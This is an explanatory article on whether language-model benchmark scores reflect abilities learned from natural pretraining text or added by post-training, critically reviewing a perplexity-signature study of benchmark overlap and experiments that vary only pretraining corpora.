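# Do AI Benchmarks Measure Abilities Learned from Natural Training Data or Added by Post-Training?

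## What is being claimed about where benchmark abilities come from?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks range from school arithmetic to answering medical licensing questions and fixing faulty code. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then train it further to shape how it answers. A high benchmark score could come mostly from either stage.

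In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks are "not foreign entities imposed on the model after training" but structured samples of abilities that emerge from in-the-wild data. They use "in-the-wild data" to mean text and code that people wrote for each other, such as news, forums, textbooks, papers and code repositories, and not for training or testing models.

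The remark about foreign entities comes from the introduction to a University of Chicago study of how far existing benchmarks measure the same abilities. The study uses benchmark signatures. A benchmark's signature is a small set of tokens (words or pieces of words) in natural text on which models' perplexities jointly predict their scores on that benchmark. The remark explains why we should expect such tokens to exist.

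### The argument, and what perplexity does in it

The argument starts from the premise that the obvious source of abilities such as commonsense, factual recall and programming is the text used in a model's first training stage. People often carry out tasks in passing when they write, so natural text is full of examples. A recipe that calls for doubling 1½ cups involves arithmetic with units. A bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, may include code repair by describing a loop that runs one step too far and giving the fix. Even if a benchmark question on either skill has never appeared online word for word, what Wu and colleagues call its "function" has appeared many times, in many wordings. They add that benchmark questions come from the same body of writing, so an overlap between a model's training text and its abilities on a test is "not accidental but expected".

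To turn this picture into a measurement they need some way of telling how familiar a model is with a piece of text. They use perplexity. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity takes the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that did come next, and is the exponential of their average negative logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

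Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the text before it. If every token has probability 0.25, the perplexity is 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options at each step. The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so a two-token text with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 also has perplexity 4. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability, so a token with probability 0.01 has perplexity 100.

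Wu and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign that the model's training data contained similar patterns, and high perplexity as a sign that it did not. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, with two qualifications. First, some text, such as the end of a long repeated list, is easy to predict whatever the model was trained on, so low perplexity can reflect the text more than the training data. Second, perplexity depends on the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) at the time of measurement, so if later training has changed the weights, the perplexity also reflects that training.

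None of this tests where abilities come from, and *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* does not present it as a test. The paper calls the argument a "rationale" and closes by asking for more work on causality. Its ICLR 2026 conference abstract lists findings about how benchmarks overlap, but none about where abilities come from.

The claim about origins makes the method plausible, but a working method gives only modest support for the claim. If perplexity on natural text does track benchmark scores, the reason may be that models learned the abilities from such text. It may also be that the developers who assemble the best text for the first stage do the best later training, so the quality of both stages would rise together whichever one produced the score. The recipe and the GitHub report are similarly limited as evidence. They show that the material for learning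 was there, but not that a model learned unit arithmetic from recipes rather than from, say, a million worksheet problems that another model generated.

### How developers train a language model

The claim depends on which stages "training" covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes data collection as the first stage. Developers gather raw text, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and adjust the balance of topics. Even in-the-wild data has therefore gone through some selection before a model is trained on it.

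Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage. The model trains for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, learning to predict the next token in a huge corpus. From billions or trillions of examples, it learns facts, grammar and whatever other regularities help with prediction.

Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, which the *International AI Safety Report* does not list separately. It still uses next-token prediction, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The data is typically more specialised, with a lot of code and mathematics and often some instructions and replies, though developers keep some general pretraining text. *ReMiT*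 (2026), a paper on guiding this stage with reinforcement learning, describes the same shift from general web text to code, science and worked reasoning. The learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the weights, falls to nearly zero during the stage. According to Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, developers use mid-training to improve mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents. Popular benchmarks also test these abilities.

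A model at this point, before any post-training, is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to shape a model's behaviour, and it takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a specific dataset, often of example requests with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and a reward signal strengthens the desirable ones. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Developers use automatic checks to improve mathematics and coding.

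*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* observes that post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. In reinforcement learning, however, the number of problems understates how much training took place, because the model learns from its own attempts and may make a great many at each problem. The small size of the dataset therefore doesn't show that post-training can add only a little ability.

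### Two readings of the sentence

Read literally, the sentence from Wu and colleagues is about benchmarks, and means that they do not present a finished model with anything alien to it. That claim is modest and probably true of most benchmarks, since they typically use ordinary language or code and cover matters that people discuss elsewhere. It is also compatible with a very large contribution from post-training. A base model might have been trained on thousands of solved algebra problems, so that an algebra test closely resembles its training data, and still get most of its eventual score from reinforcement learning.

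The stronger reading is that post-training did not install the abilities benchmarks measure, because the model had already learned them from natural text. The paper gives this reading some support. Its authors trace the tested abilities to patterns that the model encountered "during pretraining", and post-training has no role in their account. But their argument doesn't compare a model before and after post-training, as the stronger reading would require. When they later discuss an unexpected pattern in models' scores, they name post-training as one possible cause, along with contamination (the presence of test items or close variants of them in the training data). They evidently don't think scores reflect pretraining alone.

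The stronger reading, that post-training adds little to what benchmarks measure, also seems to conflict with the field's recent history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power during use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data in initial training. The stronger reading might still be right if post-training raises scores by making a model reliably use abilities it already had. Whether this explanation works depends on what it means for a model to be able to do something.

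### Capability and default performance

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, so an answer scores only if it agrees with the stored one.

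A model can fail such a test even if it has the ability being tested. It might reason correctly but present the result in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require a specific output format, and Bean and colleagues point out that the format can itself be difficult. Base models are especially likely to fail this way because nobody has yet trained them to answer in the way a test expects.

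Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to a false-belief test, which checks whether a test-taker understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to the wrong one. It would then fail the test if scored on its written reply but pass if scored on its probabilities.

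In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises their view. The condition matters because a base model may continue a question with more questions, which is different from trying to answer and failing. In practice, researchers replace trying with elicitation, which means using prompting, sampling or light training to get a model to show an ability it already has. A capability, then, is what a model can do under some feasible way of prompting or sampling it, and default performance is what it does when someone just runs the test.

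Light training fits awkwardly in that list because it can also teach a model new abilities. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) contrast a model's "out-of-the-box" performance with its potential, meaning its score after every model in the comparison has had the same fine-tuning for that benchmark. Potential is useful to measure, but it reflects what a model can quickly learn as well as what it can already do. No sharp line divides the two, which is one reason to follow *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities. It treats a capability claim as a claim about a testing configuration if the claim leaves out how the researchers elicited the behaviour.

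### Three claims that can fail separately

The sentence about foreign entities combines an origin claim, a sampling claim and a post-training claim. These are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The origin claim is that the abilities come from natural text. The most direct tests of it are experiments that change the pretraining data and hold everything else fixed. If researchers removed the natural text in which a skill occurs and the matching scores did not change, that would count against the claim. The evidence would be weak if they removed only one source, because the argument is partly that the same skill occurs in many kinds of text. A model trained without recipes, for example, can still learn unit arithmetic from chemistry notes or building forums.

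A model that reached the same scores after training only on machine-written text would be a harder case for the claim. A defender could reply that the model that wrote the text had itself learned from human writing, so the ability still comes indirectly from natural text. That may be correct, but it makes the claim compatible with nearly any result, and so much less useful for explaining how a particular model acquired a particular skill.

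The sampling claim is that benchmark items are a fair sample of those abilities. Bean and colleagues also describe items as a sample, but of all the questions someone could ask to probe a phenomenon rather than of the tasks that turn up in natural text. An item can belong to one of these populations and not the other. In their review, only 17.1% of benchmarks use random sampling even in part. About 43% contain items their authors wrote by hand, 31% contain items generated by a language model, and fewer than one in ten use complete real-world tasks. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, is an example of an unrepresentative sample. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on them is a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers.

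An artificial test item can be consistent with the sampling claim, because a puzzle invented last week can test an ability that people have displayed in writing for centuries. A score would count against the claim if it depended on something other than the ability, such as a peculiar answer format or the recall of test items that had leaked into the training data.

The post-training claim is that post-training adds little to what benchmarks measure. It is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mostly teaches a model the style and format in which to use what it already knows. Evidence against the claim would be a base model that fails a set of tasks under every feasible kind of elicitation, while a post-trained version of the same model succeeds. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on what counts as feasible. With enough attempts, even a model that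 picks at random among four options will find the right one, so a very generous allowance would make the claim trivially true. If the allowance is a single attempt with a plain prompt, the claim is almost certainly false, because a base model may not even answer the question.

Mid-training shows most clearly why the origin claim and the post-training claim need separate tests. Suppose a developer includes a lot of machine-written mathematics in mid-training, and the resulting base model does well on a mathematics benchmark with only a good prompt. Post-training has added little, as the stronger reading predicts, but the ability may come more from the synthetic problems than from anything people wrote for each other. An experiment that compares only the base model with its post-trained version could not show which source the ability came from.

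## How did the study behind the claim test it, and what did it find?

Wu and colleagues used 32 models to find signatures for 89 benchmarks, then compared the signatures to see how much the benchmarks overlap. The idea of looking for text on which perplexity predicts scores comes from work on the more practical problem of choosing a model's training text.

### A method borrowed from data selection

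The web holds far more text than most developers have the compute to train on. The direct way to compare two selections of text is to train a model on each, which takes a lot of compute. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) found a way that takes less, using 90 public models that other people had already trained. They measured each model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on text from tens of thousands of websites. They expressed loss per byte so that they could compare models that divide text into different tokens. They then picked the websites on which models with lower loss also made fewer errors on a benchmark, and trained new models on text from those sites.

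Thrush and colleagues tested the correlation by training new models on the text their method selected. Models with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better on all eight benchmarks with this text than with text chosen by DSIR, a popular method based on word statistics. The new method also roughly matched the best existing filter, which people had engineered by hand. In later, preregistered experiments, the researchers tested models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 22 benchmarks. Their method beat the hand-made filter when both chose from a fairly raw pool of text, but the two performed similarly when the pool had already been heavily filtered.

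Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, applied the same idea to individual documents. Their one-billion-parameter models did better after training on 30 billion selected tokens than on 300 billion unselected ones. They got this result only after they switched to measuring loss with six models from the first two generations of Meta's Llama. In early trials they had used models from several families, and the selected text was no better than a random choice. They attributed this to noise in the benchmark scores, because base models are sensitive to prompt wording and a wording that suits one family may not suit another.

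Wu and colleagues use the correlation on 32 models from about a dozen families. Thrush and colleagues succeeded with 90 assorted models, which suggests that mixing families need not ruin the method. But the earlier researchers could check their correlations by training on the text they picked out. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* includes no training experiments, so it has no equivalent check.

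### From a billion tokens to about thirty

The natural text comes from RedPajama, an open training corpus of web pages, GitHub code, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and question-and-answer forums. Wu and colleagues take a one-billion-token sample and split it at the spaces. For each piece, they give a model up to 30 preceding pieces as context and record the perplexity of the last token. In one example, a passage about a printing company says the city of Putrajaya is south of a country's capital, and the last token is the country's name, "Malaysia".

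The researchers keep one context in fifty, which leaves about 16.9 million. The paper gives the number before this cut as 8.45 billion, probably a slip for 845 million, since a billion-token sample cannot contain that many contexts. They use single tokens because averaging over a passage or document smooths out the differences between models that they are looking for.

Running every model on every context produces a table with 32 rows and 16.9 million columns. A second table holds the models' scores on 89 benchmarks (88 in an earlier version of the study). Most of the benchmarks come from two collections. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 27 varied tasks, such as following directions or spotting sarcasm. Others include MBPP (writing short programs), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and AbsenceBench (identifying what is missing from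 a text). Four of the 89 are MMLU subtotals, such as "humanities" and "stem", so the benchmarks are not all separate tests.

For each benchmark, the task is now to find the few columns in the first table that best predict one column in the second. Wu and colleagues begin by screening each token on its own, using the coefficient that Thrush and colleagues developed:

γ = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) × (rank(p_k) − rank(p_l))

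The sum runs over all pairs of models k and l. Here y is a model's benchmark score, and rank(p) is its rank by perplexity on the token, with the lowest perplexity ranked 1. The sign is +1 if model k has the higher score and −1 if model l does.

Suppose models A, B and C score 40%, 60% and 80%, and their perplexities on some token are 50, 20 and 5. Their perplexity ranks are then 3, 2 and 1.

| Pair | Sign of score difference | Rank difference | Product |
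|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | −1 |
| A and C | −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | −2 |
| B and C | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 |

The coefficient is −4, the lowest value possible with three models. It would be −2 if A and B swapped perplexities and +4 if the order were fully reversed.

So a strongly negative value means that better models predict the token with lower loss. Wu and colleagues describe the opposite, saying the coefficient is positive when better performance goes with lower perplexity. The mismatch probably arose when they borrowed the coefficient from Thrush and colleagues, who let y stand for a model's error. With errors, a positive value does mean that lower loss goes with better performance, but replacing errors with scores reverses the sign.

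Wu and colleagues call their coefficient a variant of Kendall's τ, a statistic that counts how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. But when no two models tie, the coefficient equals Spearman's rank correlation multiplied by n(n² − 1)/6, where n is the number of models. With three models the multiplier is 4, so a perfectly inverse ranking scores −4, as above. This explains why Wu and colleagues got 99.5% of the same tokens when they selected them with Spearman's correlation instead.

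Wu and colleagues keep both the highest 1% and the lowest 1% of coefficients, or about 338,000 tokens for each benchmark, so the reversed sign does not affect which tokens are selected. Thrush and colleagues instead start from the websites where low loss goes with good performance and work down. Because Wu and colleagues keep both ends, a signature can also include tokens that better models predict less well, which we would not expect if perplexity simply measured how much relevant text a model had seen.

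The last step is forward selection. Starting with no tokens, the procedure adds whichever one most improves a linear regression that predicts the benchmark score from the perplexities, then looks for the next, and stops when no token helps enough. The test of "enough" is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each additional predictor. For a regression like this one it is, up to a constant,

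AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared prediction errors and k is the number of fitted coefficients. A new token adds 2 to the penalty, so with 32 models it earns its place if it reduces the squared error by a little over 6%. The procedure typically stops at around 30 tokens, and these are the benchmark's signature.

That number is suspiciously close to the number of models. A regression with an intercept and 31 tokens can match any 32 scores exactly, even if the tokens are unrelated to the scores. With hundreds of thousands of candidate tokens, the procedure will nearly always find one that removes another 6% of the error by chance. The length of a signature may therefore depend more on how many models were in the study than on how many skills a benchmark requires.

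### How far the benchmarks overlap

To compare two benchmarks, Wu and colleagues standardise each model's perplexities to show which tokens are unusually hard or easy for that model to predict. They average these values over each signature and correlate the two lists of 32 averages. They compare the result with two simpler measures: how similar the questions are in meaning, according to a model that turns text into vectors, and how closely the models' scores agree in rank.

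Similarity of meaning hardly distinguishes the benchmarks, since it mostly stays between 0.1 and 0.4 whether or not two benchmarks are in the same category. Scores also distinguish them poorly, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all the others. Signatures vary much more. Their average correlation is 0.285 for benchmarks with the same function, such as mathematics or logic, and 0.105 for benchmarks with different functions. Mathematics and logic correlate at 0.21, which makes sense because they share so much reasoning.

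The pattern is less consistent within individual subjects. In science and engineering, the social sciences, and reasoning, benchmarks overlap significantly more with each other than with those in other categories. In medicine, business and language, the difference could be due to chance. Humanities benchmarks and tests of world knowledge, such as film recommendation and sport, overlap significantly less within their own category than benchmarks from different categories usually do. Wu and colleagues treat this low overlap as a real feature of tests that draw on many different cultures, but it could also mean that some signatures are picking up noise. The overlap figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

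Coding is the most isolated function, overlapping only moderately with AbsenceBench, which takes some of its material from GitHub. Wu and colleagues suggest that coding needs specialised training text and relies less on auxiliary skills. That would fit the origin claim well, because a skill learned mainly from code should mainly affect performance on code. But MBPP is the only benchmark they label as coding, so the finding rests on one test of short programs. Instruction following also depends on one benchmark, IFEval. It overlaps with logic more than some benchmarks that share a function overlap with each other, and Wu and colleagues warn that logic tests may therefore partly measure whether a model follows instructions.

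### The effect of question format

Correlations between benchmark scores are around 0.8 when the benchmarks belong to the same collection or use the same question format, significantly higher than when they share neither. Wu and colleagues report that scores on MMLU's history questions correlate more strongly with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark, but they list no history benchmark outside MMLU.

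Wu and colleagues conclude that if format does drive scores, a benchmark partly measures skill at taking that kind of test. They add that current testing may underestimate what models can do because it treats performance as competence. They also suggest that, besides post-training and contamination, scores may move together across subjects simply because every test requires reading, comprehension and following instructions.

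However, their data can't isolate the effect of format, because every benchmark they classify as multiple-choice comes from MMLU and all six they classify as true-or-false come from BIG-Bench Hard. The two collections also have different authors, subjects and scoring, which could also explain a difference in results. Isolating the effect of format would require testing the same questions in both formats.

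Whether two benchmarks share a collection or a format makes no significant difference to their signature overlap, and Wu and colleagues conclude that signatures give a truer picture of the underlying abilities. But some of the contrast with scores comes from how the two were calculated. Standardising perplexities within each model removes the model's general level, so a model with high perplexity on all text no longer stands out. The scores were not adjusted this way, so the gap between weak and strong models pushes every correlation up. A fair comparison would also subtract each model's average score, which would almost certainly lower the correlations between scores.

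The averages also leave out the regression coefficients. Two signatures can overlap strongly because the same models predict both sets of tokens poorly, even if poor prediction is associated with high scores for one set and low scores for the other. So the overlap figures show which texts the same models predict poorly, and only indirectly reflect the relation between text and scores that defines a signature.

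### Predicting the scores of unseen models

A close fit to the original 32 models is weak evidence for a signature, because there are so many candidate tokens and so few models. If the 16.9 million columns were independent random numbers, the best of them would still correlate at about 0.8 with any list of 32 scores. The useful test is whether signatures predict scores for models that weren't used to choose them.

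Wu and colleagues run a leave-one-out test on the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They set one model aside, fit the regression to the rest, predict the missing model's score, and repeat this for each model. The average error is 7.6 percentage points, compared with 18.1 when they predict that every model will get the average score.

This result is less reliable if Wu and colleagues chose the tokens once, using all 32 models. Each held-out model would then have influenced which tokens were in the regression, making the measured error too small. Repeating both the screening and the forward selection each time a model is held out would prevent this, but they do not say that they did so.

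In a smaller test, the choice of tokens seems to have been independent of the models being predicted. Wu and colleagues derived signatures from 27 models and used them to predict the scores of two others, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-RW-7B, with errors of 0.068 and 0.072. These errors are no higher than in the larger test, so leakage is probably not the main reason the method works. Two models are a small sample, though, and both are related to models among the study's 32, which include a smaller Falcon-RW and four models from the next generation of Qwen.

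The average score is also an easy baseline to beat. The models range from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to Microsoft's Phi-4, released in 2024, and nearly any indicator of overall quality would separate the two. A harder baseline would use a model's size, its average perplexity on ordinary text, or its scores on other benchmarks. If signatures beat those, they would contain information specific to each task.

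Wu and colleagues also try to show this by using one task's signature to predict scores on a different task. The average error rises to 0.223, worse than guessing the mean, compared with 0.021 for a task's own signature. They infer that each signature contains information specific to its task and not just a general measure of ability. But the 0.021 appears to come from the same models that the regression was fitted to, so the better comparison is with the leave-one-out error of 0.076. Signatures might also fail to transfer because a regression with nearly as many predictors as models is unstable, and its predictions can be far off when its predictors weren't chosen for the scores being predicted. Two signatures could therefore both reflect general ability and still fail this test.

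Several of their other checks are more reassuring. When Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Dolma, another large open corpus, the pattern of overlaps among the BIG-Bench Hard tasks correlated at 0.895 with the pattern from RedPajama. Replacing forward selection with two other standard regression methods gave patterns for MMLU that correlated at about 0.76 with the original, compared with 0.33 for tokens drawn at random from those that passed the screening. Increasing the sample from 100 million tokens to a billion barely changed the pattern. The overlaps are evidently not specific to one corpus or one algorithm. But all these checks use the same 32 models, so they can't rule out that some peculiarity of those models produced the pattern.

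### What differs between the 32 models

The choice of models is the weakest part of the study as evidence about where abilities come from. Of the 32 models, 25 were post-trained, as most of their names indicate with words such as "Instruct" or "Chat". The other seven are three GPT-2 models, three Pythia models and one Falcon-RW, all old and weak compared with the rest. The study tests no model both before and after post-training.

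In this group, the post-trained models are also newer, and were usually trained on more and better text. A token that only separated the 25 from the seven would help predict scores on almost every benchmark, and the regression could not show which of these differences was responsible.

Perplexity cannot separate these causes either. OpenAI trained the three GPT-2 models on the same text, so any difference in perplexity between them comes from their size, not their training data. Post-training can move perplexity and test scores in opposite directions, because a model trained to reply as a helpful assistant may become worse at predicting the next word of a random web page while its test scores go up. Wu and colleagues describe perplexity as reflecting exposure to training data, but their models also differ in at least three other ways (size, age and post-training).

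The study would have been much more informative about post-training if it had included pairs of base models and their post-trained versions. The two models in a pair share the same pretraining, so pretraining could not explain any difference between them. If a signature predicted the base model's score but did not predict the improvement after post-training, the improvement would have to come from something that perplexity on natural text does not capture. If it predicted both, perplexity would be tracking post-training as well, and would be a poor measure of exposure. Wu and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could add such pairs.

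Even with pairs, the study would show only that some measurements predict others. Thrush and colleagues and Shum and colleagues instead changed which text was used in pretraining. Text chosen for its correlation with benchmark scores improved those scores in small models, which supports part of what Wu and colleagues assume. Neither group compared this effect with that of post-training.

### What the signature tokens are about

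If models learn the ability a benchmark tests from a certain kind of writing, we might expect the benchmark's signature to come from that kind of writing. Wu and colleagues check this by comparing the text of each signature with a description of what the benchmark is meant to test. Signatures for knowledge benchmarks tend to match their subjects, with a similarity as high as 0.4 for social science, but signatures for more abstract abilities, such as logical reasoning, have little to do with those abilities.

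Some of the strongly predictive tokens are odd. One for coding is the word "evil" in a summary of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and one for mathematics is "price" in a passage about economics. A token for logic comes from a program that translates genetic code, which is at least a formal task. The medical example is sensible, since it comes from guidance on monitoring the hearts of patients who take methadone.

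The signs of the coefficients are also hard to interpret. Five of the seven example tokens that Wu and colleagues print have positive coefficients, including those for coding, mathematics and medicine. Read as ordinary regression coefficients, these mean that a model that is worse at predicting the token has a higher predicted score, if its perplexity on the other tokens stays the same. Positive coefficients don't refute the idea that models learn from exposure, because correlated predictors can take opposite signs in a regression even when each would have the expected sign on its own. But they do mean that we can't read a signature as a list of texts that taught the model the skill.

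Wu and colleagues give three possible explanations for the mismatch. First, a benchmark may require several skills at once, and its signature may reflect whichever skill varies most between models, such as following instructions or handling long questions. Second, some skills, including logical deduction, may leave few distinctive words in ordinary writing, so the regression uses indirect clues such as genre or connecting words. Third, a token may be statistically associated with a score even though its meaning is unrelated to the test. In their abstract, they also suggest that language models may organise meaning differently from people.

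The mixed-skills explanation is plausible and would affect how people interpret benchmarks. The suggestion about how models organise meaning needs more support. With 338,000 candidates and 32 models, many different sets of 30 tokens would predict the scores about equally well, so the set that forward selection chooses need not mean anything. This would explain "The Raven" without assuming anything about how a model represents code. It would not explain the better match in knowledge benchmarks, but that match is modest. The same text-comparison model typically gives values of 0.1 to 0.4 for the questions of any two benchmarks, related or not, so a best case of 0.4 is not far outside what unrelated texts can produce.

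The content of the signatures weakly supports the origin claim for knowledge, since a model that predicts sociology texts well would plausibly also answer questions about sociology. The content gives the claim almost no support for reasoning, mathematics and coding, where the dispute about post-training is sharpest. Wu and colleagues conclude that signatures capture "how structural properties of model training align with benchmark capability demands", and not merely whether a model has seen the required content. This conclusion is more cautious than their introduction, and because post-training is also part of a model's training, it is compatible with post-training having produced much of the score.

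## Do benchmark scores change when only the pretraining data changes?

The 32 models that Wu and colleagues compared differ in more than their training text, so a pattern among them cannot show that the text caused the differences in their scores. A better test is to train several models from scratch with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens, and change only the text. If scores differ more between texts than between repeated runs on the same text, the text must be responsible.

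Several groups have compared the benchmark scores of models that differ only in their pretraining data. They mostly test base models, so post-training can't explain the differences in scores, but the experiments also can't show how much post-training would have added. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so most of the models are small and most of the tests are easy. Two bodies of text usually differ in topic, vocabulary and quality at once, so it is hard to tell which of these affects the scores.

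### Measuring how closely a corpus matches a benchmark

*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (Chung and Kim, February 2026) examines whether models do best on the benchmarks whose vocabulary most resembles their training text. The November revision, retitled *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, adds an experiment on filtering the training text and a search for leaked test questions.

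Their measure is unigram cross-entropy (UCE), which expresses in bits how badly a corpus's word frequencies match a benchmark's. "Unigram" means that it counts single words and ignores their order:

UCE = H(Q, P) = − Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

The sum runs over every distinct word w in the benchmark. Q(w) is that word's share of all the words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share of all the words in the corpus. If a benchmark word never occurs in the corpus, Chung and Kim give it a count of one, because the logarithm of zero would make the sum infinite.

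UCE splits into two parts:

H(Q, P) = H(Q) + D_KL(Q‖P)

H(Q) = − Σ Q(w) log₂ Q(w)

D_KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) / P(w)]

H(Q) is the entropy of the benchmark's words, which roughly measures how varied its vocabulary is, and it stays the same whichever corpus we compare. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, depends on the corpus. It is zero when the corpus and the benchmark have identical word frequencies and grows as those frequencies differ more.

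Suppose a benchmark contains only three words, with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼. Its entropy is 1.5 bits. In a corpus where the same words have shares of ¼, ¼ and ½, the UCE is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits, so the KL divergence is 0.25 bits.

UCE can be used to rank corpora for one benchmark but not to rank benchmarks, because it includes an entropy term that differs between benchmarks. Chung and Kim report this entropy for eleven benchmarks, and it varies by 1.86 bits across them. The UCEs of different corpora on the same benchmark typically differ by well under one bit.

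### Four corpora and ten tests

Chung and Kim trained models with 402 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters on up to 60 billion tokens. The text came from FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), DCLM (another recent filtered web corpus), C4 (an older cleaned web corpus) or, for the smallest model only, OpenWebText. They gave the base models ten tests without worked examples. Four are about school science, four are about everyday situations, and the others are MMLU and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

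These are some of the results for the largest model, with UCE first and accuracy second:

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.65 bits, 60.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 11.21 bits, 46.6% | 11.06 bits, 48.5% | 11.04 bits, 49.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 11.62 bits, 75.1% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% | 11.39 bits, 76.3% |
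| SWAG (everyday situations) | 11.41 bits, 49.4% | 11.10 bits, 52.8% | 11.24 bits, 50.9% |

On all ten tests, the corpus with the lowest UCE gave the best score and the one with the highest UCE gave the worst. The ranking also changes from test to test. FineWeb-Edu is best for school science and worst for HellaSwag and PIQA, so the explanation can't simply be that one corpus is cleaner or better written than the others.

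The ten matches are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because similar tests have similar vocabularies and the ten tests produce only three different orders of the corpora. If we count them as three independent results, the probability of matching all of them by luck is 1 in 216, which is still low. Some of the score differences are also tiny. On Social IQA, a test about social situations, the three corpora are only 0.7 points apart, and repeated runs on the same text can differ by about as much. The MMLU results are even weaker evidence. In the February version they range from about 23% to 26%, and guessing would get 25%, so the models had learned almost nothing that MMLU could detect.

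With OpenWebText included, one test breaks the pattern. On SWAG, OpenWebText has a slightly lower UCE than C4 but gives a lower score.

About 99.9% of the words in the benchmarks, counting repeats, appear somewhere in each corpus, so the corpora differ in how often they use these words rather than in which ones they contain. Other ways of comparing vocabulary did worse than UCE. On nine of the tests, counting word pairs gave the right order seven times, and TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rarer words, did so once.

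UCE also doesn't measure the amount of training. When Chung and Kim increased the FineWeb-Edu text for their smallest model from 8.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, its UCE for ARC-Easy stayed at 11.19 bits, but its score rose from 57.0% to 62.4%. The February version attributes such gains to the model seeing each benchmark word more often. That may be part of the reason, but the longer run also gave the model about three times as much training on everything else in the text.

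### Filtering a corpus to lower its UCE

Whole corpora may differ in more than vocabulary, so for the November revision Chung and Kim filtered DCLM and FineWeb-Edu separately. They pooled the words of seven of the tests and calculated how removing each document would change the corpus's UCE. They kept the 20% of documents that did most to lower the UCE. They then trained new models on 70 billion tokens of either this text or a random 20% of the same corpus. Each result below is the average of three runs with different random starting weights and data orders.

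| Model and corpus | UCE, random to filtered | Seven targeted tests | Four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34B, DCLM | 11.17 to 10.92 bits | 58.85% to 62.49% | 46.57% to 46.22% |
| 1.34B, FineWeb-Edu | 11.32 to 10.93 bits | 59.12% to 61.85% | 42.60% to 43.40% |
| 3.33B, DCLM | 11.17 to 10.92 bits | 62.95% to 66.26% | 48.75% to 49.56% |
| 3.33B, FineWeb-Edu | 11.32 to 10.93 bits | 62.80% to 64.64% | 44.85% to 45.61% |

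The targeted scores rose by between 1.8 and 3.6 points, and the others barely moved on average.

Chung and Kim also trained the 1.34-billion-parameter model on the best-matching 40%, 60% and 80% of each corpus to see how accuracy changes with UCE. In linear fits to these results, accuracy changes by about 14 points per bit of UCE on DCLM and 8 on FineWeb-Edu.

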